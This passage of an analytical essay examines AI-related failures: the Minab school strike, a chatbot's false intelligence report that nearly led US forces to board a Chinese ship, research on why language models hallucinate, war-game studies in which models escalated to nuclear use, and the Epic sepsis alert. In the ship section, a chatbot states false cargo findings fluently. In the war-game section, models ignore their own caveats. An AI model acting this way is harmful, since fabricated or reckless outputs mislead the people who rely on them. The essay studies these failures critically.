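The software's role in choosing targets is less clear. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials as saying that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but The New York Times reports that Claude does not create targets directly and helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The base had been known for years, so the military hardly needed software to find it. Semafor's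 *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) says the compound probably came from a list that the United States had compiled over decades.

### How an old label survived

Stale data are records that were correct when they were made but became false because the world changed. They are hard to notice because a stale entry looks just like a fresh one except for its date.

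Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base in one compound, while images from 2016 show a fence between them, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). During those years, the site lost its watchtowers and gained three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls, according to Just Security. The school had been visible online for years, yet the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, still coded the building as military. CENTCOM officers reportedly used that coding to set the strike coordinates without checking it against current images.

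The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times report, says one analyst noticed the change and recorded it in 2019, but in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late, and the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. Staff reviewed the building several times after it became a school but left the entry unchanged each time.

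The images were also old. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that they were taken seven years earlier. If so, they dated from about 2019 and would already have shown the fence and probably the sports field, so their age may not explain much. Someone looking at them afresh might have recognised a school, but someone asked to confirm a known military site might have noticed nothing wrong. Newer images would have helped only if a person or program had examined them without assuming the label was correct.

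The targeting platform also displayed warnings to re-verify old intelligence. Three anonymous sources told CNN that senior commanders had bypassed such warnings, and two of them said the reason was "expediency" in the rush to supply targets for the start of the war. The New Arab adds that analysts could not update all the information before the strikes began. These accounts are compatible, since a commander may skip a check because the staff have no time to do it.

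The Pentagon had already weakened another safeguard by cutting its staff for preventing civilian harm by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's account of the Bloomberg investigation. CENTCOM's own team went from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

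According to the same account, some CENTCOM personnel expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not do so for Minab. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that nothing showed its software was at fault. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers missed.

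If the personnel did rely on Maven in this way, the lack of a warning falsely reassured them, which is a case of automation bias. The lack of a warning is informative only if the software checks for the relevant problem.

The CNN and Bloomberg accounts are hard to reconcile, since one describes warnings that commanders bypassed and the other describes software that gave no warning. The published reporting does not settle the point, but the alerts may have appeared in the older databases and not on the screens where staff finalised the strike list. If so, the people doing the last check would have had less information than those who bypassed the alerts.

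### Less time for each target

A simple calculation shows how a faster supply of targets affects human review. The numbers are an illustration, and CENTCOM's real staffing may have been quite different. If r reviewers each work h hours in a day and share n targets equally, the time available for each target is

t = 60 × r × h / n minutes

Suppose 20 reviewers, the size of the cell in the Army exercise, work 12 hours each, which gives them 14,400 minutes in total. Suppose also that 1% of the entries are stale and that reviewers miss more of these when hurried, at the invented rates in the table.

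| Targets per day | Minutes per target | Stale entries | Share missed | Wrong sites struck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 144 | 1 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 14.4 | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| 5,000 | 2.9 | 50 | 80% | 40 |

The middle row has ten times as many targets as the first and fifty times as many wrong strikes, because there are more stale entries and each gets less attention. Even so, 99.5% of the strikes in that row hit a correct site. The last row is based on a claim CSIS takes from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, in which an unnamed intelligence official says language models speed up targeting by another factor of five.

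The model is unfair to the military in one respect, because much of the checking for a fixed site such as a naval base takes place long before the day of the attack. According to Albergotti, human reviewers would also normally look at each target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before an attack. But Erfan reports that the order for an extensive assault came only in the final days of February and left staff far less time than in past conflicts.

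Fast software also doesn't force anyone to review less. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, has said that before these tools, analysts spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing them. On those figures, a target that took ten hours of work got 18 minutes of analysis. If software did all the gathering, the same analyst could spend those ten hours analysing one target, or 18 minutes on each of 33. Commanders decide how to divide the time saved between closer review and more targets, and the first day's total suggests much of it went to more targets.

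Staff can also focus on entries that the database marks as old, which they may have time to recheck even when they can't recheck everything. If a thorough recheck takes 30 minutes, the 20 reviewers can do 480 in a day. With 1,000 targets, they could recheck every marked entry if no more than 48% were marked. This assumes that recent images are already available, and a new satellite pass could take longer.

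### Whether the strike needed AI

One interpretation of the evidence is that people made this mistake and would have made it without AI. The label was already wrong by 2016, a year before Project Maven began. Officials told The New York Times that the error was unlikely to have come from new technology and probably reflected a common human failing in war. American forces had made grave targeting errors before, according to Lawfare. In 2015 they struck a medical facility in Afghanistan and killed at least 42 people, and in 2021 they killed ten misidentified civilians there, including seven children. Albergotti argues that AI would probably have prevented the Minab strike, because software can compare old and new images quickly and even an internet search could have revealed the school.

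That argument explains where the wrong label came from, but it explains less well why nobody caught it in the last days before the attack. Albergotti's sources were former military officials and people who knew parts of the campaign. They spoke in March, before CNN reported the bypassed warnings and Bloomberg reported the reliance on Maven. Even then, Albergotti described a worry that reviewers might not keep up as AI compiles targets faster.

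The other reading is that reliance on AI may help explain those missing checks. Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon's investigators listed overreliance on AI alongside old intelligence, late updates to imagery and staff cuts. Maven let personnel build and vet target lists in minutes instead of hours, and if some of them also believed that the software checked the age of its data, they had less reason to check it themselves. The claim in the headline of Erfan's newsletter that the Pentagon blames AI for the strike is too strong, because AI is only one of several failures described in the newsletter's text.

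This reading also has a weak point, because if commanders knowingly bypassed warnings, they could have done the same with a paper list. The cuts to civilian-protection staff were a policy decision that the software did not require. Nobody has shown that a slower campaign would have spared the school. At the earlier capacity of roughly 100 targets a day, most of the first day's targets would have waited, and analysts might have used the delay to update the target data, but planners could still have put the Minab base among the first 100.

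heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports an explanation that combines the two, in which outdated data went through a highly accelerated, software-supported process without sufficient human review. It fits the known facts best. The evidence for stale data and human choices is strong and comes from several directions, whereas the evidence that AI weakened the checks is plausible but rests mainly on press accounts of a review that the Pentagon had not released. None of the reporting traces the false label to an invention by a language model, which is a separate danger in intelligence work.

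Maven's logs could settle part of the dispute. They should show whether the software nominated the school or raised its priority, or whether planners loaded it from the old list, and whether a warning was on the screen when someone approved it. Records of the time spent on the Minab entry would also help, especially alongside figures from campaigns before Maven, as would the number of other first-day targets with the same warnings. If commanders approved hundreds of these targets because nobody had time to check them, the pace was an important cause. If staff had time and skipped the check anyway, that would support the first reading.

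Investigators could also establish whether CENTCOM used target vetting, an optional procedure for testing the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a campaign. The Decoder reports that CENTCOM reviewed its targets beforehand, but that it is unclear whether anyone started target vetting.

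### Findings that stayed locked up

The military normally assesses a strike in three stages. The first two establish whether the weapon hit the intended target and what damage it did, and Cohen reports that analysts finished these within a week. In the third, analysts, usually from the DIA, study all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Three sources said that nobody had ordered the third stage by early July, and they called this delay unprecedented for a noteworthy strike. A US official denied that this was a lapse and said that a separate investigation by a general outside CENTCOM was meant to replace the third stage.

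That general submitted a first version of the report in April, and CENTCOM held on to it. The official attributed the delay to failures that went back years and involved many layers. Cohen's sources said CENTCOM had let only a handful of officers see the interviews with service members, although commanders who were still launching strikes could have used the information to avoid similar mistakes. Any other targets with equally old entries would have stayed on the list while the information was kept secret.

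In July, members of Congress pressed for the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator from Virginia, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 24 July to ask what formal procedures analysts have for reporting doubts about a target, and what review follows. In mid-October, IBTimes UK's *Hegseth Advisers Plan to Withhold Report on US Strike* (2026) reported a plan to withhold the report until after the midterm elections. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), citing Bloomberg, said that the report had been nearly finished for months and that Hegseth's advisers had told staff it would not be released until after 3 November at the earliest.

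### When approval is not control

On 16 September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). This concern applies to Admiral Cooper's assurance about the final decision. Even if a person approved every target on 28 February, the person who approved the school may have had no realistic chance of recognising it as a school.

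Hansson's requirement that safety barriers be independent applies to approvals too. If three reviewers each miss a wrong target one time in ten and their errors are independent, all three will miss it once in 1,000 cases. But a false database entry that they all trust can mislead all three. The repeated reviews of the Minab building seem to have failed this way. To have real control, an approver needs information from a source other than the entry under review, time to consult it, and the authority to hold back the strike. The same difficulty applies to laws that require human oversight, including the EU's AI Act.

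Some of this independence could come from software. Targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to examine. It might well have found the school, which was visible online. But it would only produce a warning, and commanders had reportedly bypassed warnings already. A stricter design would keep any entry older than a set limit off the strike list until a named person had checked it against recent evidence and recorded the check.

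Such a block has a drawback, as the Air Force found with its authorisation rule for Patriot. But Patriot crews had very little time to respond, while a naval base does not move. Delaying an attack on a base by a few hours may lose some surprise, but that is usually far less harmful than hitting a school.

The block would also need people to clear it. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that there was no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He also said that the targeting profession had withered during two decades of counterterrorism, and that it was already hard to fill the jobs in 2017.

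## The Chinese ship report of 2026: a chatbot's error in an intelligence report

In spring 2026, during the same war as the Minab strike, US forces nearly acted on a false claim that an analyst had obtained from a chatbot. Unlike the outdated database entry behind the Minab strike, this claim had never been true. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN on 18 September, cites four unnamed people familiar with the episode.

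The analyst worked for US Special Operations Command and had information about the cargo manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. According to ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), the information came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The analyst gave it to a chatbot, which combined open sources with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other signals) and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and circulated the report.

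The military began preparing to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and one of them and a third person said aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials checked the intelligence behind the report, found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and stopped. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The claim about war is one person's judgement, and much would have depended on how the ship's crew and the Chinese government reacted to a boarding.

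### What nobody has explained

CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying. None of the coverage names the chatbot, and ynet says it is unclear whether it was a commercial product or a government system. The Pentagon and the Pacific branch did not respond to CNN, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026). US Central Command did not immediately answer a separate request for comment, according to *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026). The public account therefore rests on four anonymous people who spoke to one news organisation, and the many other articles about the episode do not independently confirm it.

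It is also unclear why officials took a closer look. If a rule required them to review the evidence before any boarding, a safeguard worked, although very late. If someone happened to be suspicious, the military was lucky. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that CNN's sources knew of comparable earlier errors. Nobody can estimate from such cases how many false reports went unnoticed, because the known cases include only errors that someone caught.

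Whatever prompted the check, it succeeded because officials examined the evidence behind the report. The staff who repeatedly reviewed the Minab building seem to have trusted the entry they were reviewing. Because a cargo ship moves slowly, the officials also had more time than the Patriot crews of 2003, who had about a minute.

### Why language models state false things fluently

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that developers train on a large body of text to predict the next word, or piece of a word, from those before it. The model builds an answer by repeatedly adding a piece that its training makes probable. "The crates hold pump parts" and "the crates hold centrifuge parts" are equally good English, and this basic procedure doesn't check either sentence against what the crates contain. A model learns grammar and tone from patterns that occur millions of times in its training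 text, but a particular fact may occur there once or never.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derive a rough minimum for the resulting errors. For example, birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it has not learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the analysis predicts that a model with only this first stage of training will give false answers about at least 20% of birthdays.

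Developers then train the model further, and could at that stage teach it to admit ignorance. But most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model whose guess has probability p of being right can expect p points from guessing and none from declining, so guessing always pays. Kalai and colleagues propose deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is the confidence that the tester demands. The expected score of a guess is then

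p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With t at 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points, and a guess is worthwhile only if it is more than 90% likely to be right.

Figures that OpenAI published with the paper show that the usual scoring, by accuracy, can hide a large difference in error rates. On a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined to answer 1%. Its GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini slightly ahead, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

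Asking a model how sure it is has limited value. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) tested leading models on very hard academic questions and asked for a confidence level with each answer. GPT-4o got about 3% right, and its calibration error, a measure of the typical gap between stated confidence and accuracy, was about 90 percentage points. The test exaggerates the problem because it excludes questions that leading models could already answer. Newer models have also overtaken all those tested. The Maritime Executive notes that recent models are less likely to make things up but still err.

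The analyst's chatbot could draw on documents, which usually makes answers more accurate. A model can still misread a document, merge facts about two different ships, or fill a gap with a plausible invention. The Maritime Executive calls the error a "hallucination", the usual word for a statement a model made up, but the published facts fit a misreading equally well.

Even a very accurate chatbot would produce mostly false alarms about cargo this rare. If, say, one ship in 10,000 carried nuclear weapons components, and the chatbot flagged every such ship but also wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the others, only about one alarm in 11 would be correct. The reports most likely to send aircraft into the air therefore also need the most checking.

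People make this kind of mistake without AI. In 2002 a US intelligence estimate wrongly judged that Iraq wanted aluminium tubes for enriching uranium, when they were for rockets. However, the estimate recorded that specialists at the Department of Energy disagreed, so a careful reader could see the finding was in doubt.

### What the formatting removed

The analyst's second use of AI added no false claim, as far as anyone has reported, but it made the existing one more dangerous. Commanders can seldom check a ship's cargo themselves, so they judge a report by its sources, its expressions of doubt, its author and whether it looks like the work of trained staff. Schuler writes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. If the analyst had forwarded the chatbot's answer unchanged, every reader would have known where it came from.

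A standard format used to be evidence of care, because producing it took time and training. Suppose half of all drafts are careful work, and 95% of careful drafts but only 20% of careless ones are properly formatted when they reach readers. The probability that a properly formatted report is careful work is then about 83% (0.95/(0.95 + 0.20)). If AI raises the share of careless drafts that are properly formatted to 95% as well, that probability falls to 50%, which is what a reader would assume without seeing the format.

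Rewriting can also detach a claim from its source or drop a "possibly" while the text still reads just as smoothly. Press coverage of this episode contains examples. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces several of CNN's paragraphs, in which officials examine a report that a special operations analyst had put together. In The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, a special operations analyst discovers that AI had generated the report, which credits the person who made the error with catching it. ynet attributes both the boarding preparations and the flights to all four sources, whereas CNN attributed each to two. A reader would notice either error only by comparing the article with CNN's original, which is easy because it is public.

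### A source for every claim

A source trail gives readers of an intelligence report the same opportunity by linking each claim to the passage it rests on. If the link for the claim about the ship's cargo had led to a manifest or intercepted message that named nuclear components, the claim would have had a basis, though the source could itself be mistaken. If the passage had named something else, the error would have been obvious. If there had been no passage, the reader would have known that the chatbot had drawn its own conclusion. Officials found the error once they examined the underlying intelligence, so a reader with working links could probably have found it before any aircraft took off.

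Such a trail has weaknesses. A language model can cite a real document that does not support the claim, so someone has to read the document. Some readers will lack clearance for intercepted communications and must rely on a colleague who has it. At five minutes a claim, checking a report with 20 claims takes an hour and 40 minutes. But the plan to board depended on a single claim, which would have taken five minutes to check.

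According to Schuler, the Pentagon's principles already require military AI to be traceable. But CNN found that organisations use different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying what AI produces. The number of users is also growing. The Jerusalem Post quotes a memo on the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy that promises leading models to three million civilian and military personnel, "at all classification levels".

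### When models recommend the next move

In the ship case, the chatbot supplied an assessment and people decided what to do about it. The January strategy also covers AI support for decisions, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. Researchers have tried to learn what language models would recommend in a crisis by having them play national leaders in war games.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), an early study of this kind, used five models that are now long out of date, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each simulation, one model played all eight fictional nations for 14 turns, each representing a day. On every turn, a nation could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27, which ranged from trade agreements to nuclear attack. A separate model, GPT-3.5, described the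 consequences. The simulations began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no conflict.

All five models escalated in some form, in ways that were hard to predict, and most did so even from the neutral start. They tended to enter arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base lacked the later training that makes models follow instructions and avoid harm, so the researchers reported its results separately.

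*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Each player led one of two rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention, and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war, and the models saw them described in words, without numbers.

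In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in limited strikes, short of all-out war. The table shows the share of each model's 14 appearances in which it reached a given level. When a model played itself, each side counts as one appearance.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | Full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
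| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 never deliberately chose full nuclear war. The game occasionally replaced a player's action with a more extreme one to represent accidents and miscommunication, and this happened to GPT-5.2 on two turns when it had already chosen drastic steps. Only Gemini chose full nuclear war itself, and it did so once. No model made even a minimal concession, although eight of the 30 options were concessions.

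GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 1 of its 6 appearances in open-ended games (17%) and in all 8 of its appearances in games with a deadline. If deadlines made no difference and the appearances were independent, a difference this large would occur by chance about 0.3% of the time. The appearances were not fully independent, since some came from games that the model played against itself. Payne also acknowledges that the games with deadlines used different scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change. Still, anyone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have badly misjudged how it behaves under pressure.

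The models often expressed doubts that did not change their actions. In one game, Claude wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of escalation, but threatened a strategic nuclear strike on the same turn. In another, Gemini noted that its opponent's repeated bluffs might conceal a real attack, then forecast that the opponent would only make a threat. A commander who read such a caveat could easily assume that the advice already allowed for the danger.

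### Do war games tell us about real advice?

Critics can object that these games are too artificial to show much about real use. Payne's games had victory conditions, so a player that made concessions risked losing. Some of the instructions also encouraged boldness, such as a statement that the model's opportunity "may not come again" and a description of one of the two leaders as unpredictable. No people played the same games, so it is unclear how much of the escalation came from the models rather than the rules.

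Rivera and colleagues accept that their prompts probably affected the results, and they advise against treating the results as strong evidence of how such systems behave in general. But they argue that military users would also give a model goals and a history of the conflict, so similar behaviour could appear in practice. They also think busy officials may come to follow a model's advice with little thought, in which case the model would effectively be making the decisions.

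Payne answers that the scenarios are deliberately artificial and that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. The games are a tool for studying crises, useful if researchers first establish where the models do and do not reason like people. This is a good defence of the method, but it does not make the 95% figure a forecast. The comparison between conditions is more informative than the overall rate, because both conditions shared most of the game's artificial features.

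Payne cites a 2024 study in which Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and national security experts the same US-China crisis. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario. That sensitivity could also make the problem easier to fix. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes two simple, non-technical changes that substantially reduced escalation in an existing war game, and argues that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. The result is encouraging, but GPT-5.2 was also restrained until it faced a deadline, so these changes need testing under time pressure too.

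Keeping language models away from launch decisions would not have prevented the ship episode. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI in the wider network of sensors and intelligence systems may give leaders false confidence in what they know. A boarding based on a chatbot's mistake would also have looked deliberate to China. In Payne's game, too, only the player who had an accident knew it was one, and some models planned to exploit the impression it made.

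An experiment closer to real use would give officers a crisis in which one intelligence report is false. It would vary whether officers had a model's advice, faced a deadline, and saw a source for each claim. Researchers could count how many officers in each group ordered the boarding, and how many opened the source first.

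## The Epic sepsis alert: a hospital model that missed most cases

Officials stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship by checking a single report. Hospital staff have to make such checks many times a day because software scores every patient day and night and many of its warnings are wrong.

Sepsis is a severe reaction to an infection in which a patient's organs begin to fail. About one in three people who die in American hospitals have it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Early treatment saves lives. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research that links each hour of delay to a 4% rise in mortality. But the early symptoms are vague, and doctors miss many cases.

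Epic Systems, whose medical record software runs in more than half of American hospitals, built a model to alert staff to sepsis sooner. The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model was a logistic regression that turned items from a patient's record into a score from 0 to 100. Epic trained it on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The software recalculates the score every 15 to 20 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8, and Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, chose 6.

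### The test at Michigan Medicine

Hundreds of hospitals were using the model by 2021, when Michigan researchers published what they described as its first independent test. They examined 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them, or just under 7%.

The researchers first measured how well the scores ranked patients, using the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would give 1. Epic's documents reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

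The results at the hospital's threshold were as follows.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model detected 843 of 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. It raised alerts in 18% of all hospital stays, and only 12% of those alerts were correct. It still did better than chance, since alerts on a random 18% of stays would have found about 460 cases.

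The rarity of sepsis explains much of this. If p is the share of patients with the condition, s the sensitivity and f the share of patients without the condition who trigger an alert, then

positive predictive value = s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

At Michigan, f was 17%, about half of s, but there were 14 patients without sepsis for every patient with it, so false alerts far outnumbered true ones. With s and f unchanged, about 6% of alerts would be correct if 3% of patients had sepsis, and 45% would be correct if 30% did. Both sepsis rates are realistic. *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring*, a rival company's press release published by Health IT Outcomes, puts sepsis at 2 to 4% of acute-care patients and 20 to 40% of those whom doctors already suspect of having it. A test that works well on suspected cases can therefore work poorly when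 used to monitor all patients. For half of Michigan's alerts to be correct with s unchanged, f would have had to be about 2.3%.

### Thirty-eight alerts for one late treatment

According to Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that Michigan's threshold was low and suited a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients. Epic said that ward doctors and nurses would use a higher threshold, and that hospitals should tune the model before using it. But Michigan's threshold was within Epic's recommended range, and a higher one would have missed even more cases. Changing the threshold also could not have improved the AUC of 0.63, which covers every possible threshold.

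Epic had a better argument about the patients whom doctors were slow to treat. Of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged, 183 had not received antibiotics in time, and Epic said staff might otherwise have missed them. That is one such patient for every 38 alerts. If each check takes ten minutes, staff spend a little over six hours to find one patient whose treatment is late, which many hospitals would consider a good use of time.

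The calculation assumes, however, that staff check the thirty-eighth alert as carefully as the first. During the test period, the model flagged about 22 new patients a day. Fewer than three of them had sepsis, and only about four a week had sepsis and were treated late. Staff can stop using alerts after so many false alarms, which clinicians call alert fatigue. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory* reports that Epic's model sent so many alerts that doctors ignored them or hospitals turned them off. When staff do respond, false alarms can also harm patients by leading to unnecessary antibiotics or taking attention from someone sicker. Researchers have separately tested how nurses react to wrong predictions.

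### Inputs that leak the answer

Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, blamed the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's on how Epic had defined sepsis. In the training data, Epic counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, though billing practices vary. It also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Developers had in effect trained the model to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, which did little to help it find cases that doctors overlooked. Singh said Epic's definition mattered less to patients, but he did not call its analysis wrong.

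The model also used antibiotics as an input, which leaks the diagnosis when a doctor orders them for suspected sepsis. The order raises the patient's score, and the software then warns the doctor about a condition the doctor already suspects. When the model is tested on past records, this warning counts as a correct prediction.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured the effect in 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine. They took each patient's highest score over three periods: the whole stay, the time before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis, and the time before the first sign that a clinician suspected it. That sign was an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test of lactate, a substance that often builds up in the blood of patients with severe sepsis.

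| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before first sign of suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had acted before the patient met the criteria. Many of the warnings credited to the model in the second row therefore still came too late to help. In the third row, the model performs no better than chance.

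Besides leakage, the drop could have come from records containing less information early in a stay. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that ignored clinicians' orders and used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The simple model's AUC fell about three-fifths as much, which suggests that the difficulty of early prediction accounts for much of Epic's drop and leakage for a good part of the rest. Taking each patient's highest score may also have given higher scores to patients without sepsis, because they often had days of scores, while half of those with sepsis met the criteria within five hours.

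Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, tested the model in two county emergency departments and also found that it performed poorly. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. One likely reason is that sepsis is hard to tell apart from the other problems of very sick people. These differences in patients between hospitals are a distribution shift that a developer with data from three health systems could easily miss.

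### Why asthma seemed to protect pneumonia patients

Kamran and colleagues could expose the leak by cutting off the records at the right moment, but this method would not have revealed an error in an older pneumonia project. Researchers had trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. The most accurate were neural networks, which pass their inputs through layers of calculations that people cannot easily read. A less accurate model used readable rules, including one that assigned patients with asthma a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

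The pattern was real. The computer scientist Caruana (2017) explains that doctors considered asthma patients with pneumonia to be at very high risk, so they often sent them to intensive care and treated them aggressively. These patients also tended to seek help sooner. They survived more often because of this care, which the model would have recommended taking away.

Some invented numbers show why testing on past records would not help. Suppose that 10% of all pneumonia patients die, and that asthma patients die at a rate of 5% with intensive care but 25% at home. A model that predicts 5% for asthma patients is exactly right on the old records. It is also right on a million new ones, provided hospitals keep treating these patients intensively. If a hospital then relies on the prediction to send 1,000 of them home, 250 die instead of 50. The records show

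P(death | asthma, usual care)

but the decision depends on

P(death | asthma, sent home)

and hardly any past patient supplies information about the second. Collecting it would mean sending asthma patients home to see how many died, which would be unethical.

The researchers decided that the neural networks were too risky and used logistic regression. Caruana reasons that the networks had probably learned the asthma rule too, and that even if someone removed it, nobody would know what other harmful patterns remained. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) supports this worry with a later readable model, in which a history of chest pain or heart disease also appears to lower the risk. Caruana considers that model good for a health insurer, which needs to predict deaths under the care that patients usually get, but not for choosing treatment. Doctors could spot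 the asthma rule because they knew it contradicted medicine, but a harmful rule that sounded plausible would be much harder to notice, even in a readable model.

### The revised model

Epic released a new version in 2022. The company recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data and changed its definition of when sepsis begins, according to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*. The new definition, Sepsis-3, is an international standard based on worsening organ function around the time of a suspected infection. In a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Epic said that Sepsis-3 did not exist when it built the first model. The new model combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

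The updated model performs clearly better than the original. A 2025 study in the emergency department of MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, found an AUC of 0.90 for the updated model and 0.77 for the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, then followed 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. They set the model's threshold at each health system so that it detected 60% of sepsis cases.

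| Health system | Share with sepsis | AUC | Positive predictive value | Sepsis cases excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 20% | 20% |

The original model, run alongside the new one, had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84, and between 7% and 14% of its alerts were correct. The new model kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians suspected sepsis, with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.90. Its typical lead over the clinicians ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours.

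Most of the model's alerts are still false. MetroHealth had the best AUC but a lower share of correct alerts than Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. To find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts. The threshold needed for 60% sensitivity ranged from 14 to 37 across hospitals, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many cases or give its staff too many alerts.

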